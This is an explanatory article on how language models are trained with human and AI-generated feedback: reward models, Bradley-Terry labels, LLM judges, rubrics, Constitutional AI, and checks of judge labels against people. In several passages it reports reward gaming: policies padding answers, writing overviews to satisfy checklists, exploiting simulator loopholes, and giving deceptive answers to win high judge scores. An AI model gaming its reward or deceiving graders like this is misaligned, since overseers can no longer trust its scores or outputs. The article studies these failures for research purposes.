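# Simulated and AI-Generated Feedback in Language Model Alignment, and the Need for Human Evaluation

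## Human, indirect and simulated feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of answer people pick. OpenAI mentioned the method in its announcement of ChatGPT, and leading developers have used it since. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many teams now get some or all of their judgments from another language model, from a program that imitates human raters, or from records of what people do for other reasons, such as voting on a forum.

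A team can train a model on substitutes for human feedback and get good training scores without anyone having judged a single answer. Kirk, Bean and colleagues found in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) that most published studies in this position do ask people to judge the finished model. Whether they need to depends on what the substitute stood for and how the team used it, both of which are hard to understand without knowing the training procedure.

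### The usual pipeline

A language model begins as a text predictor. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the full training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

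The standard way to train a language model to follow instructions comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect roughly 10,000 example questions with good answers, mostly written by people, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model then writes several answers to each of a set of new prompts, and people compare them. A record that people preferred one answer to another for the same prompt is called a preference label.

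Next comes the reward model. This is a second language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, altered so that it puts out a single number for any answer instead of more text. Its training data are the preference labels, on about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case. To turn "A beat B" into numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons in which r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers:

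P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) is about 7.39 / 10.11. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training consists of adjusting the reward model to lower the average penalty over all the labels.

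Only the gap between the scores matters here, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. If the trained model's answer to a prompt scores 3 points above its earlier answer, the reward model is in effect predicting that a rater would choose the new answer about 95 times in 100. That prediction could be badly wrong, and nothing inside the training loop checks it.

The last training step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this would drag the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

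average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. A small one lets it chase reward. After that comes evaluation, in which people may compare the new model's answers with those of an older one. The share of comparisons that the new model wins is its win rate.

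Training procedures in practice have become more complicated than this. Some teams skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimisation, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training. But every step after labelling is the same regardless of who or what supplied the labels. When a language model supplies them, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

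Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that the pipeline also assumes that some reward function in the human governs the feedback, and that a neural network can approximate it. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives each answer a single strength for all raters. If half the raters love a terse answer and the other half hate it, it gets the same fitted score as the alternative, just as it would if nobody cared either way.

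### Where the judgments come from

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of a model's outputs. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected such judgments for machine translation. Sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between translations in pairs. The students agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the pairwise choices. Students were also not very consistent with themselves when they judged the same item again, with an alpha of 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for pairwise choices. A reward model trained on the ratings still improved the translation system by more than one point of BLEU, an automatic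 score for overlap with a reference translation. Inconsistent human feedback can therefore be useful, but it is an imprecise standard for checking a substitute.

Indirect feedback is a training signal inferred from something other than a person's judgment of the output. On eBay, customers searched in Spanish and clicked on product titles machine-translated from English. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, scored each clicked title by the share of its words that also occurred in the query. A customer searching for "candado" (a lock) is better served by a title with that word than by one with the synonym "cerradura", and the score reflects this even though the customer never gave an opinion on any translation. Forum votes work in a similar way. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning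 for Large Language Models*, describe preference datasets that count the answer with more upvotes as the better one.

Simulated feedback comes from a model or program meant to predict what people would say. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used BLEU to simulate human ratings of translations. They treated a sentence's BLEU score as the true expert opinion, then distorted it in three ways to imitate human raters. They rounded it to a few levels, like a star rating. They added random noise, with a spread fitted to 7,200 sentences that several crowdworkers had rated (raters disagree much more about middling translations than about very good or very bad ones). They also skewed the scores, as a rater who thinks everything is poor would.

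Researchers use the terms "indirect feedback" and "simulated feedback" inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues classify programs that play the part of a human rater as simulated feedback when they survey older work, but as indirect feedback when they survey work on large language models. Jiang and colleagues count forum votes as simulated feedback. It's safer to go by what produced the labels than by what they are called.

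### Predicting people or applying principles

The term AI feedback covers any judgment that a language model produces for use in training, but the judge's purpose matters for the team's decision. Some AI judges are meant to predict which answer people would choose, while others are meant to apply written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

Suppose a user asks how many sleeping pills are safe to combine with wine. One answer gives a number, and the other declines and suggests calling a pharmacist. Eight out of ten raters prefer the number, but the AI judge picks the refusal. If the judge was meant to predict human preferences, it made a mistake, and enough such mistakes make it a bad judge. But its choice was correct if it was meant to apply the rule "do not give dosages for combining drugs with alcohol", and the raters' preference then shows only that the rule is unpopular.

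Agreement with people is the right test for a judge meant to predict their preferences. For a judge that applies principles, we need to know both whether it applies them correctly and whether the principles are good. People can help with both questions, but we can't settle either by counting how often they agree with the judge. Similarly, if the finished model has a poor win rate among ordinary users, the judge may have misread its principles, or the low rate may result from principles that the developers meant to enforce.

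Actual systems do not clearly separate predicting what people would like from applying a stated principle. In the version of the constitutional method that Lambert describes, the judge must choose the answer that is both higher in quality and closer to the stated principle. Judging which answer is "higher in quality" seems much like guessing what people would like. A team that uses such a prompt is claiming both that its judge predicts human preferences and that it applies the principle correctly, and should probably test both claims.

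### What the feedback is for

Substitute feedback also does different jobs, and evidence that it does one of them well tells you little about the others.

Substitutes for human feedback are most obviously used to train models for release, where the labels shape the product and their systematic mistakes reach users. They also stand in for people in research on training methods. Nguyen and colleagues ran a simulation to find out whether a translation system could learn from ratings at all before anyone paid for a full user study. Nobody was going to use the resulting translator, so the artificial rater did not need to be right about each sentence, as long as a method that worked with it would also work with people.

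A metric or a language model can also score a finished model in place of people, but these scores can be misleading. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that the automatic metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, overstated the gains of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Evidence that a judge is reliable for one use doesn't carry over to other uses. For example, a judge might give slightly too much credit to long answers. This flaw does no harm when the judge compares two finished models that write at the same length. But a model trained on the judge's scores learns to pad its answers, because padding earns reward. When the judge is used to compare two training methods, the result depends on whether both lead to the same amount of padding. If they don't, the study may favor the method that produces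 more. A high agreement rate between this judge and people, measured on answers that existed before training, would support using the judge to compare finished models. It would provide very little evidence about how the judge would perform in training, which produces kinds of answers that didn't exist when agreement was measured.

Human feedback has a milder version of the same problem. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a model may not be the people whose ratings trained its reward model. Even when humans provide both the training ratings and the evaluation, the two can therefore reflect different standards.

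### Simulated raters before language models, and after

Work on dialogue systems used simulated users in 1997, long before large language models. The simulated user was then a table of probabilities for the next user action given the system's last one. It had no goal and no memory of anything earlier, so it could contradict itself. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes a much better simulated user for training a system to book cinema tickets. The program drew a goal from a file (a film, a theatre, a date, a number of seats) and kept a stack of things still to ask or tell. It counted a conversation as successful only if the system answered its questions and booked the right tickets within a limited number of turns. The paper used a program because reinforcement learning takes so many conversations that starting from scratch with real users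 was impractical.

Li and colleagues thought simulators built from hand-written rules were fairly safe for training dialogue systems. They worried more about simulators learned from data, because a dialogue system could exploit their loopholes to achieve false successes, making its measured quality "misleadingly high". The usual plan was to train on a simulator first and then on real people. Years later, *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) still listed the gap between simulated users and humans as an obstacle to training.

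In machine translation, moving from simulated to real ratings went badly at first. Nguyen and colleagues had found that realistic amounts of simulated noise did not significantly hurt learning. After years of simulation, Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first real-world application at eBay, using 148,000 star ratings from customers on about 69,000 translated titles. Training on the stars brought no significant improvement, although training on search clicks did work. When experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their ratings showed no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). A reward model trained to predict simulated scores reached a correlation of 0.88 with them, while one trained on the real stars reached 0.12. The simulated ratings were noisy but still based on the quality of the translation, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that eBay's customers were rating the photograph,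 the product or the whole purchase.

Direct human feedback nevertheless prevailed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. By 2019 researchers had applied the idea to language models, and later work used it for summarisation and then for InstructGPT. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, few of the 22 papers from before large language models used direct human feedback, but it was much more common in the 50 later papers.

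Substitutes for human feedback began to return in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which gave RLAIF its name. The new substitute was a language model that had usually learned from human feedback, so it was a far more capable judge than BLEU or a set of rules. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls RLAIF a default method and advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. He also reports that it has not completely replaced human data, which companies still regard as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of a bias that the judge repeats in every label.

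## How a model is made to give feedback

To get a preference label from a language model, researchers show it two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and record how strongly it favors each. Small choices about how the question is worded and laid out can bias thousands of labels in the same direction. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the choices researchers at Google made when labelling summaries of Reddit posts and, separately, chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

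### Labelling a pair of answers

The prompt to the judge starts with an instruction. Lee and colleagues wrote a short version, telling the judge that it is an expert rater and asking it for the better summary. They also wrote a long version, which resembles the guidelines for human annotators and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A team that wants its judge to apply principles would put them in this instruction. A few solved examples may follow, then the post, the two summaries, and a last line, "Preferred Summary=", for the judge to complete with a 1 or a 2. For harmlessness, the judge has to pick the *more* harmful reply, so the team must reverse the result before training on it.

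The judge came from PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. It had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning or specifically to rate answers. In the main experiments, the Large version labelled answers for a policy built on the Extra-Small version.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge reasons before it chooses, takes two calls. The first ends with a request to explain which summary is better, and the judge writes a short rationale. The second contains the original prompt, the rationale and the "Preferred Summary=" line.

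At that point the judge assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. The team takes the probabilities of "1" and "2", ignores the rest, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The result, called a soft label, distinguishes a 95% probability of "1" from a 55% probability, which a bare "1" would not.

Judges also favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ran each pair twice with the order reversed and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, and so picked two different summaries. The Large judge did this on 18% of pairs, the Small judge on 21% and the Extra-Small judge on 56%. In these cases, the Large judge chose the first position 94% of the time, while the Small and Extra-Small judges chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time. To correct for the bias, Lee and colleagues ran every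 pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

One of the Reddit posts came from somebody who had adopted kittens with a parasite and wanted the adoption fee back. Summary A explains that the agency had refused liability for vet bills and names the infection, Giardia. Summary B just mentions a parasite and a hoped-for refund. Suppose that with A shown first, the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.4 and "2" a log-probability of −1.6 (these numbers are invented). Then

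P(A preferred) = exp(−0.4) / (exp(−0.4) + exp(−1.6)) = 0.670 / 0.872 = 0.768

With B shown first, suppose the judge gives −0.6 to "1" and −1.0 to "2", which now stands for A:

P(A preferred) = exp(−1.0) / (exp(−0.6) + exp(−1.0)) = 0.368 / 0.917 = 0.401

Both times, the judge chose the summary that came first. But it preferred A more strongly when A was first than it preferred B when B was first, and the average keeps that difference, giving a soft label of 0.585 for A and 0.415 for B. Averaging works well if the position bias is about equally strong in both orders. Otherwise, some of the bias remains in the label.

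The reward model then learns from the soft label instead of from a plain "A won". With a plain label, the reward model can always lower its penalty by pushing the two scores further apart. With the soft label the penalty becomes

−0.585 × log P(A) − 0.415 × log P(B)

where the probabilities again come from the Bradley-Terry formula. This is lowest when A scores 0.34 points above B. There the penalty is 0.68, whereas a gap of 3 points would cost 1.29. So the reward model learns that A is slightly better and has no reason to exaggerate.

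Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of responses with a model costs 6 cents, including showing the pair in both orders, compared with 67 cents for a human annotator. They used 2023 prices and left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling system.

### How accurate the labels were

Lee and colleagues measured agreement with people by turning each soft label into a single choice and counting how often it matched the human choice. On summaries, the Large judge agreed 78.0% of the time, the Small judge 73.8% and the Extra-Small judge 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Position bias probably contributed to the Extra-Small judge's poor result, since its choice followed the position on more than half of the pairs.

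The prompt mattered less than the size of the judge. With the Large judge, agreement with people came out as follows:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Long instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
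| Long, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Detailed instructions helped with summaries but made little difference on the other tasks. Reasoning helped in most cases. Solved examples improved the harmlessness labels but made the other two tasks slightly worse, and eight examples with the long instruction lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. To check whether they had picked a bad example, Lee and colleagues tried ten different ones with the short instruction. None did better than using no example. Each task had only 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, which gives every percentage a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

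The team tried to improve the labels by having the judge write 16 rationales instead of one, with some randomness in the wording, and averaging the resulting labels. Agreement instead fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with a little randomness and to 72.8% with a lot. In one of the high-randomness rationales for the kitten post, the judge credited summary B with mentioning Giardia, which only summary A mentions.

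The Large judge's 78% agreement with human raters seems about as high as agreement among people, which earlier researchers at OpenAI had estimated at 73 to 77% on the same summary dataset, but the comparison favors the judge. Lee and colleagues tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are presumably easier, while the human range covers the whole dataset. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where they applied no such filter, the best prompts reached only 69.1% and 72.1%.

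These labels also depended on more human work than the term "AI feedback" suggests. The posts, conversations and candidate answers came from existing human preference datasets. The researchers wrote the instructions and chose the examples by hand, and they used the human labels to choose the labelling prompt for each task. A team without human labels could follow the same steps, but it would have to guess which prompt in the table to use.

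The percentages are only of historical interest because PaLM 2 is long out of date. Position bias is still worth measuring for any new judge, and doing so requires no human labels.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without people labeling harmful answers. They started with a chatbot trained solely for helpfulness, using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests.

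In the first stage, this chatbot corrects its own answers. The researchers give it a red-team prompt, a message written to bait it into a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then give it a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. When instructed to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The chatbot critiques and revises its answer four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers, along with the helpful chatbot's answers to ordinary questions so that the new model stays useful.

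Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised about as well without them. Critiques did help smaller models. The researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Another language model, the judge, receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for the two options become a soft label, as in the later work at Google. Each comparison uses a principle drawn at random from another list of 16, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout.

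Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model for reinforcement learning.

Reasoning caused a problem that the agreement rates above do not show. After writing "so (A) is less harmful", a judge gives (A) a probability close to 1, even when the choice was close. The labels are then no longer soft, and the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues used a crude fix, forcing every such probability to between 40 and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 points between the two scores, so no single comparison can push them far apart.

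The paper's abstract calls the list of principles "the only human oversight", but this is true only of harmlessness. People still supplied:

- both lists of principles, which the researchers chose in what they call an ad hoc way
- solved examples that showed the model how to critique, revise, compare and reason
- 42,496 of the red-team prompts (a model wrote another 140,335 by imitating them)
- the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and the human feedback behind the helpful chatbot that wrote the first answers, critiques and revisions
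- a human evaluation stage, in which crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models

The method removed human labels from one half of the objective. It also gave a few researchers great influence, because their 16 principles determined what more than 180,000 labels would reward. Bai and colleagues say a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite the principles in future.

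### Scoring without a reward model

Lee and colleagues call the procedure described so far canonical RLAIF. It trains the reward model on answers from the beginning of training. As the policy improves, its answers become less like those early ones, and the reward model has to score a kind of text it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. A team can periodically collect new labels and retrain it, but that takes a lot of time.

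Their alternative, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model. During reinforcement learning the judge reads each new answer on its own and rates it from 1 to 10. Again the team reads off probabilities instead of taking the written number:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + ... + 10 × P(10)

and then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1, and a linear rescaling turns this into a reward of 0.36. Should the policy's next answer move a little probability from 7 to 8, the reward goes up, even though the most likely rating is still 7. Training depends on such small differences, and whole-number ratings would hide them.

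Direct scoring also has no order to swap, since the judge sees only one answer. But it makes a large judge expensive. In the canonical procedure the judge labels each pair once, before training starts, whereas now it has to rate every answer that the policy writes. Lee and colleagues used the Extra-Small PaLM 2 as the judge for this reason. (Human raters still preferred the resulting summaries to those from canonical RLAIF with a judge of the same size.)

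Removing the reward model cures the staleness, but the judge's own biases remain.

### Rubrics

A judge asked only for a rating from 1 to 10 has to decide what makes an answer good. Since 2025 many researchers have instead given the judge a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this at the data company Scale AI for medical and scientific questions. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer directly, and they wanted a comparable check for questions where that isn't possible.

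Each item in the rubric has a weight w, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₖ)

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (apply the formula, recommend about 150), three important ones (justify the partial dose, show the steps, use the patient's data), one optional item and one "pitfall" item about the risk of overcorrection. In training, essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the weights in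 this rubric add up to 5.3.

An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but then recommends the full 780 mEq at once, meets two items and scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.32. Because the score is a weighted average, an answer gets credit for the items it meets even if one of its failures could harm the patient. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt (16 in this case) and makes those with above-average scores more likely, so the effect of a 0.32 depends on how the other answers score. If all 16 recommend the full dose, training still reinforces the ones that do best on the other items.

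Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This worked somewhat better than the fixed formula in their tests, but they couldn't tell how the judge arrived at the rating.

GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for the main datasets, working from reference answers that came from experts or stronger models. A smaller experiment compared rubrics by author on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written the criteria. Policies trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the model was given a reference answer and 32.0% if it was not, while policies trained on ratings without any rubric scored 23.9%. It seems that a model can write a rubric about as useful as a physician's if it has a good answer to work from, which moves the human contribution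 from the rubric to the reference answer. However, GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and judged the evaluation, so a policy that had learned to suit that judge would look better than it was.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how well judge models of various sizes could tell an answer that a practitioner had approved from a deliberately damaged version. Having a rubric helped every judge, especially the small ones.

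A model can write a rubric without a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model read several answers of varying quality to a user's instruction and listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. For 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users, a judge model rated two answers on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Language models are bad at counting, so for questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, a model also wrote a small program to check, and the researchers included its result in the average. The answer with the higher weighted total was labeled as preferred.

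Viswanathan and colleagues needed no human labels, but people did intervene in two places. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, because this satisfied the checklist. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. They also assessed checklists for 50 instructions by hand, and preferred those built from sample answers to those written straight from the instruction by 56% to 38%. GPT-4o also preferred them, on a larger set. On comprehensiveness, however, the hand check rated the sample-answer method higher, by 82 to 74, while GPT-4o rated the other method higher, by 69 to 65. This disagreement may mean little, because the two sets of instructions differed. But human opinion is especially useful on comprehensiveness, because a judge using a checklist can't mark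 an answer down for failing a requirement that the checklist omits.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a baseline in which people supply only the instructions for writing rubrics. From the prompt alone, the judge outlines what a strong answer needs to cover and writes four to seven questions, which it then uses to choose between two answers. By 2026 rubrics had also spread to tasks where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the approach depends strongly on the quality of the model that checks the rubric items.

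### Judges that reason

Researchers got the PaLM 2 judge to reason by prompting it. Newer judges are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and researchers now train them specifically to grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such judges at Meta from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models.

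They took OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of correctness and had it score answers from 0 to 9, keeping its reasoning as well as its scores. The smaller judges first learned to imitate both. Then they practised with reinforcement learning, where a judge that gives the score ŝ when the standard is s earns

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

and −1 if its output is not a valid score. Missing by 2 points costs almost nothing (the reward is 0.95), but scoring a 7 as a 0 brings the reward down to 0.40. In practice this step mostly taught the judges to finish properly. Before it, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves endlessly, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

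During policy training, the judge scores each answer as in direct RLAIF, by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Writing a chain of thought about every answer takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues gave the judge as many processors as the policy, 32 each, for runs of about 120 hours.

People wrote the prompt's grading rules, which cover instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, but they did not supply the scores. All the agreement figures in the study compare a small judge with gpt-oss-120b, so they don't measure whether people would agree with either. This matters because policies trained with the reasoning judges learned to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b by giving deceptive answers.

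Other researchers are bringing human judgment back into this step. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people to improve a judge that writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. A separate model lists one to five decisive points about the answers, each of which must be checkable against the text. Another model then checks how well the judge's critique, with the final choice removed, covers those points. A preference label alone would not show whether the judge had picked the right answer for a bad reason.

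### Models that judge their own answers

In most of the work so far, the judge was larger than the policy, or at least a different model. If a model can usefully grade its own answers, a team can train it without a stronger model. Lee and colleagues reported one such case when they applied direct scoring to helpfulness. The judge and the starting policy were the same version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and raters preferred the trained policy to the original.

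In *SIGMA* (2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple had one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write training tasks and rubrics, check both, grade the answers and learn from the grades. They wanted to make the model behave more safely according to a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why.

The model first invents situations in which an AI system could go wrong. For each one, it writes a pair of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has authorised an action, which changes the right behaviour. It also writes a rubric, a good answer and some bad ones. It then checks that the rubric fits the Model Spec, that the good answer passes the rubric and that the bad ones fail it. The model also attempts both tasks, and at least one attempt must fail, which removes tasks that are too easy. If a check fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again. This process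 produced 14,274 prompts.

For training, the model grades each answer twice. R_rubric is the share of rubric items that the answer meets, and R_spec is the share of the Model Spec's eight sections that it complies with. The reward is the product, R_rubric × R_spec, so an answer needs to score well on both. Using R_spec alone raised the model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of compliance with harmful requests, from 22.6 to 26.7. With both, the score fell to 14.9.

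General self-grading against a list of principles may be too lenient. In a pilot with simpler prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that every sampled answer written with the Model Spec in view passed the model's own check against it, so the check provided no training signal. The specific rubrics and the requirement that at least one attempt fail made self-grading informative.

People wrote the Model Spec, a short list of domains and threats, and the prompts that run the process. They adapted the Model Spec largely from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The model had also been fully trained before this process began, so it didn't learn to judge from the Model Spec alone. The automatic checks can catch a rubric that contradicts its own sample answer. They are much less likely to catch the model's misunderstanding of a passage in the Model Spec, because the same misunderstanding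 would shape the task, the rubric, the answer and the grade.

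## Checking a model's labels against people before training

Before a team trains on a judge's labels, it can find out how often people would have chosen differently. This takes a few hundred human labels, far fewer than training requires. The team draws a random sample of prompts, has several people label the answers, and compares the judge's labels with theirs and their labels with one another's. Then it reads the pairs of answers on which the labels differ.

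### Collecting the human labels

Suppose a company plans to train a customer-service chatbot on 50,000 pairs of answers, with a judge supplying the labels. It should draw about 200 prompts at random from those 50,000 and have the chatbot write two answers to each, because those are the questions and answers that the judge will face. A public test set or a hand-picked sample could be much easier or much harder. (Lee and colleagues' 78% agreement on summaries, for example, came only from pairs on which the human rater had been highly confident.)

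At least three people should label each pair, without seeing the judge's choices or one another's. Collecting 600 labels would cost about $400 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents each.

The judge should also get the instructions the people got. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate a shopping chatbot's replies from 1 to 5, and compared the results with the average rating of three people. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with the people on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.398. With the guideline the human annotators had used, it was 0.757. Llama 3.1 8B went from −0.539 to 0.644.

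A negative alpha means that the judge did worse than chance. Llama did badly partly because it had the scale backwards (a 5 stood for a harmless reply), and reversing its scores would have raised its alpha to 0.391. The guideline's effect on ratings of bias and personalisation varied from model to model. Still, a terrible first result may come from a bad prompt, so the prompt is worth checking before giving up on the judge.

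### Agreement rate and kappa

Start with the judge and one of the people. In each of the 200 pairs, call the longer answer A and the shorter one B. Their choices might look like this:

| | Person chose A | Person chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose A | 110 | 35 | 145 |
| Judge chose B | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The agreement rate is (110 + 40) / 200 = 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

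That sounds decent, but a program that always chose the longer answer would agree with this person on 125 pairs, or 62.5%, without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. It asks how often two raters would agree if their choices had nothing to do with each other, given how often each of them chooses A. The judge chose A in 72.5% of pairs and the person in 62.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is

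0.725 × 0.625 + 0.275 × 0.375 = 0.556

and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.44

The program that always picks the longer answer gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on how the letters A and B are assigned to the answers. If the company had assigned them at random, both raters would choose A about half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50. It therefore helps to report the agreement rate alongside kappa and explain how the letters were assigned. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two raters, missing labels and rating scales.

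### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how often the people agree with one another. If two people also agree on about 75% of the pairs, the judge agrees with each of them about as often as another person would. If they agree on 95%, the judge's labels fail to capture something that people recognize.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so the human agreement rate isn't the highest score a judge could get. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each person spots it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A judge that always spotted the better answer would agree with each person 80% of the time. The rate between two people is lower because both make mistakes.

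### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that a model judge passes if it represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's own members does.

The check leaves out one annotator, say Ann. For each pair of answers, it compares the share of the remaining annotators who agree with Ann to the share who agree with the judge. The one with the higher share gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. In an invented example with 100 pairs, they tie on 60, the judge has the higher share on 22, and Ann has the higher share on 18. The judge therefore gets a point on 82% of the pairs and Ann on 78%.

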